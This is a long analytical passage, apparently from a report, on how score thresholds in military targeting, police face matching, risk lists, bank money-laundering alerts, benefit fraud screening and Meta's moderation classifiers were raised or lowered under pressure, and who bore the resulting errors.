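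The Pentagon dropped the cut-off in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former military targeting specialist who now works on protecting civilians, partly agrees. The military rarely compared predicted deaths with actual deaths, and he questions whether a limit is useful if nobody can trust the prediction. Fraud scores have the same calibration problem. David Deptula, a retired general, thinks limits near zero do harm because they prolong a war and give a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

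Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, says there is strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off number is low, because commanders get a clear message from the top. He would worry less about losing the cut-off if he saw the military learning from its errors. His argument and Garlasco's are compatible. A number can make commanders more careful even when it is inaccurate, but the Pentagon needed to count the dead afterward to know which number to choose.

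### AI targeting in 2026

The main American system is now Maven, built by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson writes that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status in March 2026 and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map, so the figure doesn't show how many strikes depended on a score.

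Hudson complains that after a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the military to pause, bring in independent auditors and explain publicly what happened. Critics raised a related problem at a Washington hearing in September, warning that software may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That pace encourages the kind of hasty checks that Israeli officers described.

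Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it makes targeting more accurate. The investigation, which Airwars also published as *Maven's dawn* (2026), examined the system's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. This is a reason to doubt the advocates' claim, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because more strikes or looser approval rules could have had the same effect. To separate these possible causes, investigators would need to know what the software recommended before each strike, which definition of a target applied and who approved the strike.

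## Police face matching and risk lists under demand for leads

Most of what outsiders know about thresholds in Gaza comes from anonymous officers. In Britain, police chiefs' documents record why they raised the national face-matching system's threshold in September 2024, why they lowered it a month later, and how the changes affected the number of possible matches.

### The Police National Database reversal

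Police use this system after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe, often from CCTV or a phone. The software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and returns a list of faces whose similarity scores reach the threshold. The Home Office says forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test in the winter of 2023, while working to increase the number of searches significantly. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), says the laboratory shared draft findings of possible bias in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Ministers first heard about the bias in October,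 the same month the council reversed its decision.

The public did not find out about the bias until December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of it only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

According to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The documents also record complaints from forces that a tactic that used to work was producing "results of limited benefit". Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database, defended the reversal in a statement carried by the news site DESIblitz. She said police had not taken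 the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, as Jones told Parliament in March 2026. The chief constable hears from colleagues whose searches return no matches. People whom the software wrongly suggests as suspects usually never find out, so they can't complain. Abimbola Johnson, who chairs the independent board scrutinizing the police's race action plan, said the plan's meetings had included very little discussion of facial recognition. The private-cost formula predicts a lower threshold under these conditions, even if everyone involved wants to be fair.

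### Who the software wrongly suggests

The laboratory's test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a wrong face. At a threshold of 0.90, none of these searches returned a wrong face.

| Person in the probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
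| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The widely reported finding that wrong matches are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women comes from the 0.80 column. The White women's figure there probably represents a single search out of about 800, so the exact ratio means little, although the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the difference between the two groups grows from 10 percentage points to 57, so someone looking only at the ratio would think the lower threshold was fairer.

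A wrong match harms the person in the database who resembles the probe, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who the wrong top matches would be if the ethnic mix of the probes matched its arrest figures. Black people would appear in about 10% of the probes but make up 25% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.70. For Asian people the figures are 8% and 31%, and for White people 82% and 43%.

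Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the wrong matches in the test but created a different racial gap. Among people who were in the database, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. It was therefore somewhat more likely to miss a Black suspect than a White or Asian one.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office's summary, at the police setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the test, that rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting is almost certainly about 0.80 or lower. Depending on the exact threshold, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database might return a wrong face anywhere from one time in ten to seven times in ten.

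### What the missing matches contained

When the match rate fell from 56% to 14%, the number of searches that gave detectives anyone to look at fell from 560 to 140 per 1,000. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer such searches each month.

The forces treated these as lost leads, but that depends on what share of the 420 contained the right person. Nobody has published that share, which is the marginal precision of the change, and the laboratory's figures allow two very different guesses.

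If the chiefs had raised the threshold to 0.90 and the software had performed as it did in the test, it would have found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and returned no wrong faces. All 140 remaining matches would then have been correct, which implies that about 152 of the 1,000 probes showed somebody in the database. At the old setting, the software would have found nearly all 152, and the other 408 searches would have contained only wrong faces. Raising the threshold would therefore have lost about 12 correct identifications.

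For that to be true, about 48% of searches for people outside the database must have returned a wrong face at the old setting. The laboratory found 33% at 0.70, but the real database holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test did, which makes mistakes more likely.

The second guess is based on picture quality. The laboratory's photographs were mostly clear, but CCTV stills often aren't, and a blurred picture of the right person can score well below 0.90. If blur was the main reason scores were low, most of the 420 matches could have been correct. Some must have been wrong, because otherwise there would have been no bias for the higher threshold to reduce. But 300 correct matches would fit the published figures about as well as 12.

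If the police consider missing a suspect ten times as bad as a search that suggests only innocent people, the cost rule justifies the reversal only if at least 39 of the 420 were correct. The reversal was clearly right if 300 were correct, but if only 12 were, it was wrong unless missing a suspect is at least 34 times as bad. The chiefs could have estimated the number by taking a few hundred searches whose best match fell between the two thresholds and checking how many led to an identification that other evidence confirmed. They may have done so privately, but in the documents that have come to light, they based their case on the number of leads.

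The match rate has since risen further. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The total is close to the Home Office's 25,000 a month, so it probably describes the same database. Without knowing the settings, outsiders can't tell whether the increase from 56% came from a lower threshold, more photographs in the database or a different way of counting.

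### The police's case for more matches

Police have a serious argument for tolerating wrong matches. An offender they fail to identify may attack someone else, and a match only starts an inquiry. If the two rounds of human review and the search for other evidence work as intended, a wrong match takes up a few minutes of staff time, so a low threshold makes sense.

Face matching can also have large benefits. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took around fourteen days without face matching and typically minutes with it. After the riots of summer 2024, face matching led to 127 arrests, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). These figures are good evidence for having the software but little help in choosing its threshold, because nobody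 has reported how many of those 127 people would have scored below the stricter one.

Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. But catching violent offenders is more than a convenience, and Blakeman's defense depends on whether the human checks protect the people the software wrongly matches.

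The police inspectorate has since examined those checks at the Home Office's request. In 2025, it had added to the demand for leads by urging forces to "fully exploit" face searches before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the inspectorate's findings, published on November 11, 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action. Officers also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

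So the checks exist but are uneven. They are also harder than they sound, because software that searches 19 million photographs for the closest resemblance will show the reviewer unusually good lookalikes. By November 2025 forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, which is mildly reassuring. But CaraComp notes that, according to the inspectors, police did not always log their searches, and a suspect who never hears about the search is unlikely to report it as the cause of an arrest. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, a response from the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

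### The replacement algorithm

A better model could make most of this dispute unnecessary. The database runs a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia after a competition that took account of test performance. In the laboratory's test, the Idemia algorithm found every true match and returned no wrong faces for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Police still have to find out whether the same range of thresholds works as well with real probe images.

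In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in the new year. In late March Jones said they would take place "in the coming months", as part of a £26 million national system. The inspectors' report in November still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were still using the old one during the inspection.

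### Twelve names for each district in Los Angeles

Police also use scores to decide whom to watch before a crime. LASER, a Los Angeles Police Department program that began in 2011, listed people it called chronic offenders. Its original scoring gave five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on the person's record. Each recent contact with the police added one point. Officers received bulletins about the people on the list and were expected to watch them.

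The department told each of its districts to keep at least 12 people on the active list, with several more in reserve, and that quota set the threshold. Suppose the twelfth-highest score is 23 points in a violent district and 7 in a quiet one. Someone on probation whom officers have stopped twice has 7 points, which is enough for the list in the quiet district but far too few in the violent one. If violence then falls in both districts, the lists stay the same length and the scores needed to get on them drop.

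Unlike an alert cap, a minimum acts as a quota, because a district with only five dangerous people still has to find seven more.

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the department's Inspector General, found that 44% of the people listed as chronic offenders had one or no arrests for violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. This would be expected if districts were filling their lists with weak cases. But the review also found that officers chose people inconsistently, so the minimum may not have been the main cause. The points alone could produce the same result, since a gang member on probation with an old handgun arrest had 15 points before committing any violence. A short arrest record also does not prove that someone is harmless.

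People could also move up the list without doing anything new. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent time with the department for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), noted that people with many points attract more police attention, and that the resulting stops give them more points.

The argument for such a list is that a small number of people commit much of a city's violence, and watching them is less intrusive than stopping everyone in their neighborhood. That argument supports a short list of strong cases, but not a minimum number of names. The department suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018 and ended LASER the following spring.

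### Chicago's list of 400,000

Chicago police used the Strategic Subject List to rank people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The 2013 version named 426 people, far fewer than the final one. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that three of the 405 people killed in the city over the next year were on the list. It also found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects.

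Three deaths among 426 people is about 47 times the rate for the whole city, so the ranking had some predictive value. It still missed more than 99% of the victims, and the obvious way to miss fewer is to add names. The department later extended its scores to about 400,000 people, equal to roughly 15% of Chicago's population. Even if all of a year's 405 victims had been among them, 99.9% of the people with a score would not have been killed that year.

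Police sorted people with scores into tiers and gave most attention to the highest, so a score alone did not flag someone. Chicago's Inspector General found the scores and tiers unreliable in *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department had not trained officers properly to use them and had weak controls over who could see them. The models could also count arrests against people who were never convicted. Without clear instructions on how to use a score, each officer who looks one up has to pick a threshold alone, and two officers may treat the same person very differently. The department had stopped using the list by the time the advisory came out.

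### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has software that assesses how likely an arrested immigrant is to flee or endanger the public. It used to recommend either detention or release in many cases, and an officer made the decision. In *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018), Reuters reported that ICE had changed the software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. The change stemmed from the new administration's order to use detention much more widely.

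Removing the software's option to recommend release had the same effect as lowering the threshold for detention to zero, because even the lowest-risk person could no longer be recommended for release. This required no change to the risk scores. Officers could still overrule the software, so the human check remained on paper.

The software kept rating people's risk, which later let lawyers in the class action *Velesaca v. Decker* measure the change using ICE's own records for its New York office. The office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. The drop is too large to attribute to a few cautious officers, but it can't all be attributed to the software either, because the policy behind the new version also applied to officers.

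An elected government can decide to worry more about people absconding than its predecessor did, and it could act on that by setting a stricter threshold. But under any threshold above zero, some people would score low enough for release. In March 2020 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, found that ICE's New York office was probably breaking the law by detaining nearly everyone, and ordered it to resume deciding each case individually. The order did not cover ICE's other offices.

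## Fraud and money-laundering alerts under savings targets and staff limits

American banks must look for signs of money laundering among their customers and report them to the government. Benefits agencies look for fraud among the people they pay. Both use software to flag cases, but pressure on costs has moved their thresholds in opposite directions. The main difference is who bears the burden of a false flag. Several large banks raised their thresholds until a small staff could handle the alerts. Agencies in California, Michigan and the Netherlands lowered theirs and cut off benefits to large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong.

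| | A false flag | A missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Bank looking for money laundering | The bank pays an investigator to review it | Other people suffer from the crime, and the bank pays only if a regulator finds out |
| Agency looking for benefit fraud | The claimant may go without income until the agency accepts the claim | The agency loses money and may face a scandal |

### U.S. Bank's fixed number of alerts

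A bank that has reason to suspect a transaction of $5,000 or more must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank failed to file thousands of these reports. The bank's monitoring software had two parts. One scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer and added up each account's scores every month. The other ran 22 rules, called queries, that looked for suspicious patterns.

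According to the *Complaint* (2018) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the software's vendor recommended that the scoring component produce a fixed number of alerts each month. U.S. Bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from the six queries that produced the most.

A separate rule stopped the queries from generating alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days. Such a rule can keep investigators from reviewing the same activity twice. But U.S. Bank applied it however suspicious the new activity looked, and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. Such a report is a good reason to keep watching an account. A review of just three queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

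The bank also did not review some of the alerts its systems generated. In June 2013, a check of wire transfers found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, though that count may include duplicates. The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had about 30 investigators, and it paid them so little that competitors hired them away. Years earlier, one employee had noted that the number of query alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

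### What lay below the caps

From 2007, U.S. Bank staff reviewed samples of cases just below the query caps, so the bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The complaint gives 30% to 80%, probably the range across the same reviews.

When half of the additional alerts would warrant a report, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if a missed report is at least as bad as a needless review. A needless review takes some of an investigator's time, so the case for lowering the thresholds was clear, and some employees asked for this. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews. FinCEN concluded that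 the bank stopped testing because the results kept exposing a problem it wasn't fixing.

How far the bank should have lowered the bar is harder to say. Later checks looked at other groups of cases that the bank had not reviewed:

| Cases checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Transactions just below the query caps, 2010–11 | 50% led to a report, on average |
| 68 accounts below the query caps, 2013 | 38% had activity with no reasonable explanation |
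| 97 accounts below the cap on scored alerts | 22% had activity with no reasonable explanation |
| 24,179 alerts from the bank's later reanalysis | About 9% led to a report |

These results are not strictly comparable. An outside consultant checked the two small samples and counted accounts that were only "potentially productive". The reanalysis also covered high-risk customers and money transfers that the software had never monitored. But we would expect this pattern if the strongest missed cases were just below the caps. At 9%, reviewing every extra alert is worthwhile only if a missed report is at least a little over ten times as bad as a needless review.

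The case against the cap on scored alerts is even weaker. The consultant estimated that keeping it at 1,000 a month instead of 500 between April 2006 and December 2008 would have produced 561 more reports. Staff would have had up to 16,500 extra alerts to review, and perhaps only one in 30 would have led to a report. A manager could reasonably have spent the money on the queries instead, since their yield was far higher, but U.S. Bank also capped those.

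A report records a suspicion, so these figures measure how often the bank's own investigators, or its consultant, thought a case needed explaining, not how many customers were laundering money. The reanalysis led the bank to file 1,528 reports that its alert suppression had delayed, covering more than $318 million of transactions. The reanalysis mostly covered six-month periods, but the caps had lasted at least five years, so the bank probably missed many more reports.

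### Hidden caps and a personal penalty

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Compliance employees avoided telling the OCC about the caps. When new officials took over the program in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, saying that regulators already knew and had at least tacitly approved. In 2013, employees mentioned the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer deleted the references.

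An independent check of the software might have exposed the caps sooner. The OCC had called for proper validation since 2008, but the employee who managed the software wrote the reviews himself and had a colleague sign them. The colleague checked whether the documents made sense but tested nothing. The manager told him that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands". FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case.

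The vendor's advice is a fair defense of the original 2004 setting, but not of keeping the caps after years of tests had shown what they missed. In the settlement, U.S. Bank admitted the main facts, and FinCEN credited it with cooperating and with having since invested heavily in its monitoring.

U.S. Bank also had a public warning from another bank's case. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that Wachovia had capped alerts to match its available staff. Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks and routinely adjusted its software to keep alerts on those customers at around 300 a month. Each alert covered 1,400 transactions on average and sometimes as many as 30,000. After the bank removed its caps in April 2009, monthly wire alerts varied and at times passed 500. The steady 300 should have looked odd to anyone who saw it, since criminals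 have no reason to keep their activity constant.

Wachovia also weakened the review that followed an alert. In 2008, one unit cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring them for investigation. A later check of 100 of these alerts found signs of suspicious activity in 85. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings, and its penalty was $110 million, according to FinCEN's *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010).

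In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. Two subordinates had told him they thought the system was inadequate because of the caps, and he had received memos describing the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". Kenneth Blanco, FinCEN's director, said LaFontaine's actions had stopped the bank from properly filing "many, many" reports. A personal fine makes a manager bear some of the consequences of missed cases. But this fine came about six years after the bank began removing the caps, and a manager under pressure to control this year's budget may give little weight to a risk that distant.

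### TD Bank's frozen rules

TD Bank limited its alerts mainly by refusing changes that would add to them. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a meeting about the list of high-risk countries whose transactions the software monitored. Senior managers approved only changes that would have no effect or "lower the volume of false positives", so staff could remove a country that was no longer high-risk but could not add a new one. A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash machines would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

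Some thresholds were poorly suited to the transactions they covered. Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. TD Bank monitored it with rules designed for wire transfers, one of which applied only when at least $10,000 arrived within five business days. The bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. In 2020 it dropped a plan to add Zelle to existing rules on terrorist financing because they would have generated too many alerts. Staff asked for a separate Zelle rule that October, and the bank introduced it in February 2023. In the meantime, managers called new rules "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

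Managers also suspended other rules temporarily and never reinstated them. In 2011, they "paused" a rule on large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. The bank had no rules at all for many transactions. The Justice Department, quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, said that TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024.

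TD Bank blamed technology for the delays. It spent three years upgrading its software and then began replacing it, and it froze most changes during both projects. The freeze lasted for most of seven years. A short freeze is sensible while engineers move rules between systems, but FinCEN attributed these delays to severe underinvestment. The executives responsible had listed running the program within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. TD Bank admitted only the facts in its criminal plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account. FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and estimated that it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

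### California stops 1.1 million claims

By late 2020, California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), faced a fraud scandal. A temporary federal program let people certify their own eligibility for benefits, and criminals were filing claims under stolen names. The EDD estimated that it had paid $810 million on claims in the names of people in prison (California State Auditor, 2021).

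In December 2020, California's unemployment agency hired Thomson Reuters to screen nearly 10 million claims for fraud. The software flagged 1.1 million of them. The agency stopped payment on all the flagged claims without warning and told the claimants to verify their identity. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises lawmakers, found that 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate. Those claimants went several weeks without benefits.

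The screen's precision was therefore 45% at most, and its false positive rate was at least 6%. The agency's own account, as reported by the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2022), is slightly different: it suspended 1.48 million claims, and about 37% of the people who needed to verify their identity did so. If everyone with a suspended claim needed to verify, about 550,000 people did. The two accounts may therefore differ mainly over how many claims the agency suspended.

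The true precision may have been much lower, because the agency counted claimants who did not verify their identity as fraudulent. Many had already run out of benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up after trying to send documents. Earlier in the pandemic, each of the agency's field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached anyone. Under this definition of fraud, the software appears to find more fraud when the agency makes it harder to reply.

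The agency reported its refusals selectively too. It told the Legislature that it had disqualified or denied 705,000 claims by June 2021. Over the same period, it had disqualified 3.4 million claims because claimants failed to provide information it had requested. It said it had interpreted "found ineligible" to exclude people who broke only the state's procedural rules. About 200,000 of those people appealed, and 78% won.

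In its response on the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* page, the agency defended itself by saying that domestic and international crime rings had mounted "unprecedented attacks". The threat was real, and the state could expect to recover little of the money it paid to criminals. Thomson Reuters says that another of its fraud tools helped California identify and prevent up to $60 billion in fraudulent claims. But a savings figure depends on how fraud is defined, and an agency that treats a failure to respond as fraud will count some honest people's unpaid benefits as savings. The State Auditor found in February 2021 that the agency did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked.

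The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested giving people 30 days' notice before stopping their payments, which would have let criminals collect for another month. Suppose every flagged claim paid $300 a week. Four more weeks would have cost the state up to $600 million on the 500,000 claims that nobody verified. Stopping the 600,000 legitimate claims for four weeks withheld $720 million from people who were out of work. Most of them presumably got the money later, while the state would have lost its $600 million for good. But people can lose their homes after a month without income, and the agency's budget doesn't include that loss.

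EPIC, an American privacy group, has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters. It says the company keeps control of its Fraud Detect software under most contracts, so agencies often don't know how the software generates alerts. That would make it hard for an agency to judge a threshold. But California's agency could know that a flag was only a suspicion without understanding the scores, and it chose to stop payments before checking the flagged claims. In 2022, the Legislative Analyst's Office advised lawmakers to reject new Thomson Reuters contracts.

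### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan let software decide many unemployment fraud cases by itself. From October 2013, a system called MiDAS compared what unemployed workers and their former employers had reported. If the records differed, it sent the worker a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in the first month and claimed benefits in the next two could appear to have hidden wages.

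The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a worker accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, which gave it a financial reason to find fraud as well as prevent it. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of MiDAS's automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

U.S. Bank needed an investigator for every alert, but Michigan could use MiDAS to accuse another worker at almost no cost. Automation had removed the one expense that might have limited the number of flags. In court, the state argued mainly that the workers had sued too late and could not claim damages. Neither argument would justify the fraud findings, even if correct. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle the case.

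### The Dutch label "intent or gross negligence"

In 2013, journalists revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians into the Netherlands to register briefly and collect benefits, and parliament demanded tougher action. The government also expected the extra work against fraud to pay for itself through money recovered or never paid out. Under such a target, investigators get credit for the money they reclaim but not for finding that a family was entitled to its benefit.

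The tax office, which paid childcare benefits, often reclaimed a full year's money because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It labelled some parents "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from the usual payment plan, so they had to repay everything at once, often tens of thousands of euros. The label was supposed to describe a parent's conduct, but the office often applied it just because the debt was large. A large debt was poor evidence of intent, since a small mistake could produce one.

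The officials had a better legal defense than Michigan's officials had. They said the law required them to reclaim the full amount, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. But the law did not require them to infer intent from the size of a debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry concluded in its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed the families.

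### British child benefit in 2025

A British case in 2025 also began with a savings target. Ministers expected to save £350 million over five years by stopping child benefit for people who had moved abroad. The tax authority, HMRC, suspended payments to thousands of families whose travel records seemed to show that they had left the country and not returned. Many had only been on vacation, including some from Northern Ireland who had flown home through Dublin. HMRC apologized and said it would give people a month to reply before suspending their payments, much as the Legislative Analyst's Office had proposed in California three years earlier.

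## Social media moderation under crisis, politics and revenue

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to score posts, comments and advertisements, and removes many of them before a person reviews them. It lowered its thresholds when war broke out in October 2023 and raised them in January 2025, shortly before a new US administration took office. It set the threshold for suspected fraud by advertisers so high that it kept selling ads to companies it thought were probably scammers.

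### Lower thresholds after October 7

Violent posts surged after the Hamas-led attack on Israel. Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Oversight Board, an independent body that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta accepted that it would remove more innocent posts in order to miss fewer harmful ones while human reviewers were stretched.

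The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, describes how Meta's software removed a video and then rejected the user's appeal, without any human review. The video appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, with injured and lifeless people on the ground, some of them children. Meta restored it behind a warning screen only after the Board took up the case.

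The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta's software rejected the appeal because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The case is stronger evidence against automatic appeals than against the lower threshold, because consulting a classifier again is unlikely to correct an error made with high confidence.

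Meta limited the damage from some mistakes by withholding "strikes", which it normally gives users when it removes their posts and which can lead to a suspension. It did this when software removed a video for matching one that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board welcomed this but said it was not enough to protect people documenting possible war crimes. The Board also accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures.

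On December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta had still not restored the old thresholds. The Board criticized the effects of the change but made no formal recommendations, so Meta, on its *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) page, promised no further updates. A year later, Meta said it had reversed its wartime policy changes but did not say when, according to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*. The temporary thresholds could have lasted from nine weeks to about 14 months.

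### A 25% threshold for Palestinians

The Board gave no figures for the thresholds, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported some. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) describes how managers turned up Instagram's filters for hostile comments across the region, and then again in the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' summary of the story, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, says the threshold fell from 80% to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. It lists Lebanon, Syria and Egypt among the affected places, while the Board mentions only Israel and Gaza, so the two accounts may not describe exactly the same filters.

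Meta said more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum. The BBC later saw messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

If the scores are accurate probabilities, each threshold implies how bad it is to leave a hostile comment up compared with suppressing an innocent one:

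| Threshold | Implied harm of missing a hostile comment, if suppressing an innocent one counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3 |

As with fraud, a rise in the number of hostile comments would not by itself justify any of these changes. A war could justify the move to 40%, because each threat or call to violence may do more harm. But it is hard to see why a hostile comment from the Palestinian territories should count as twice as harmful. Between 60% and 75% of the comments scoring from 25% to 40% would be innocent.

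Meta has a better defense if the scores were inaccurate. Its software performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, and if it scored hostile comments in that dialect too low, a 25% threshold for those comments might have been no stricter than a 40% threshold elsewhere. Meta could have checked this by having Arabic speakers read a sample of comments that scored between the two thresholds, but it has published no such check.

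While one group faced an unusually low threshold, comments in Hebrew got much less scrutiny. According to The Intercept (2023), Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the equivalent Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data.

Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries, which it said were not necessarily representative. The cases show that many people believed Meta had silenced them unfairly, but they can't show how many mistakes came from the lower thresholds.

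Meta also applied its rules differently to different users. Around October 20, it began allowing footage of the hostage-taking shared to condemn or report the attack, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, which are supposed to protect certain users from mistaken removals. It extended the exception to everyone else on November 16.

### Raising the bar in 2025

In December 2024 Meta said its error rates were "too high" and that it was removing too much harmless content, as The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* (2024) reports. The next month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video that automatic filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, while Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything. According to the transcript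 published by Tech Policy Press, Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

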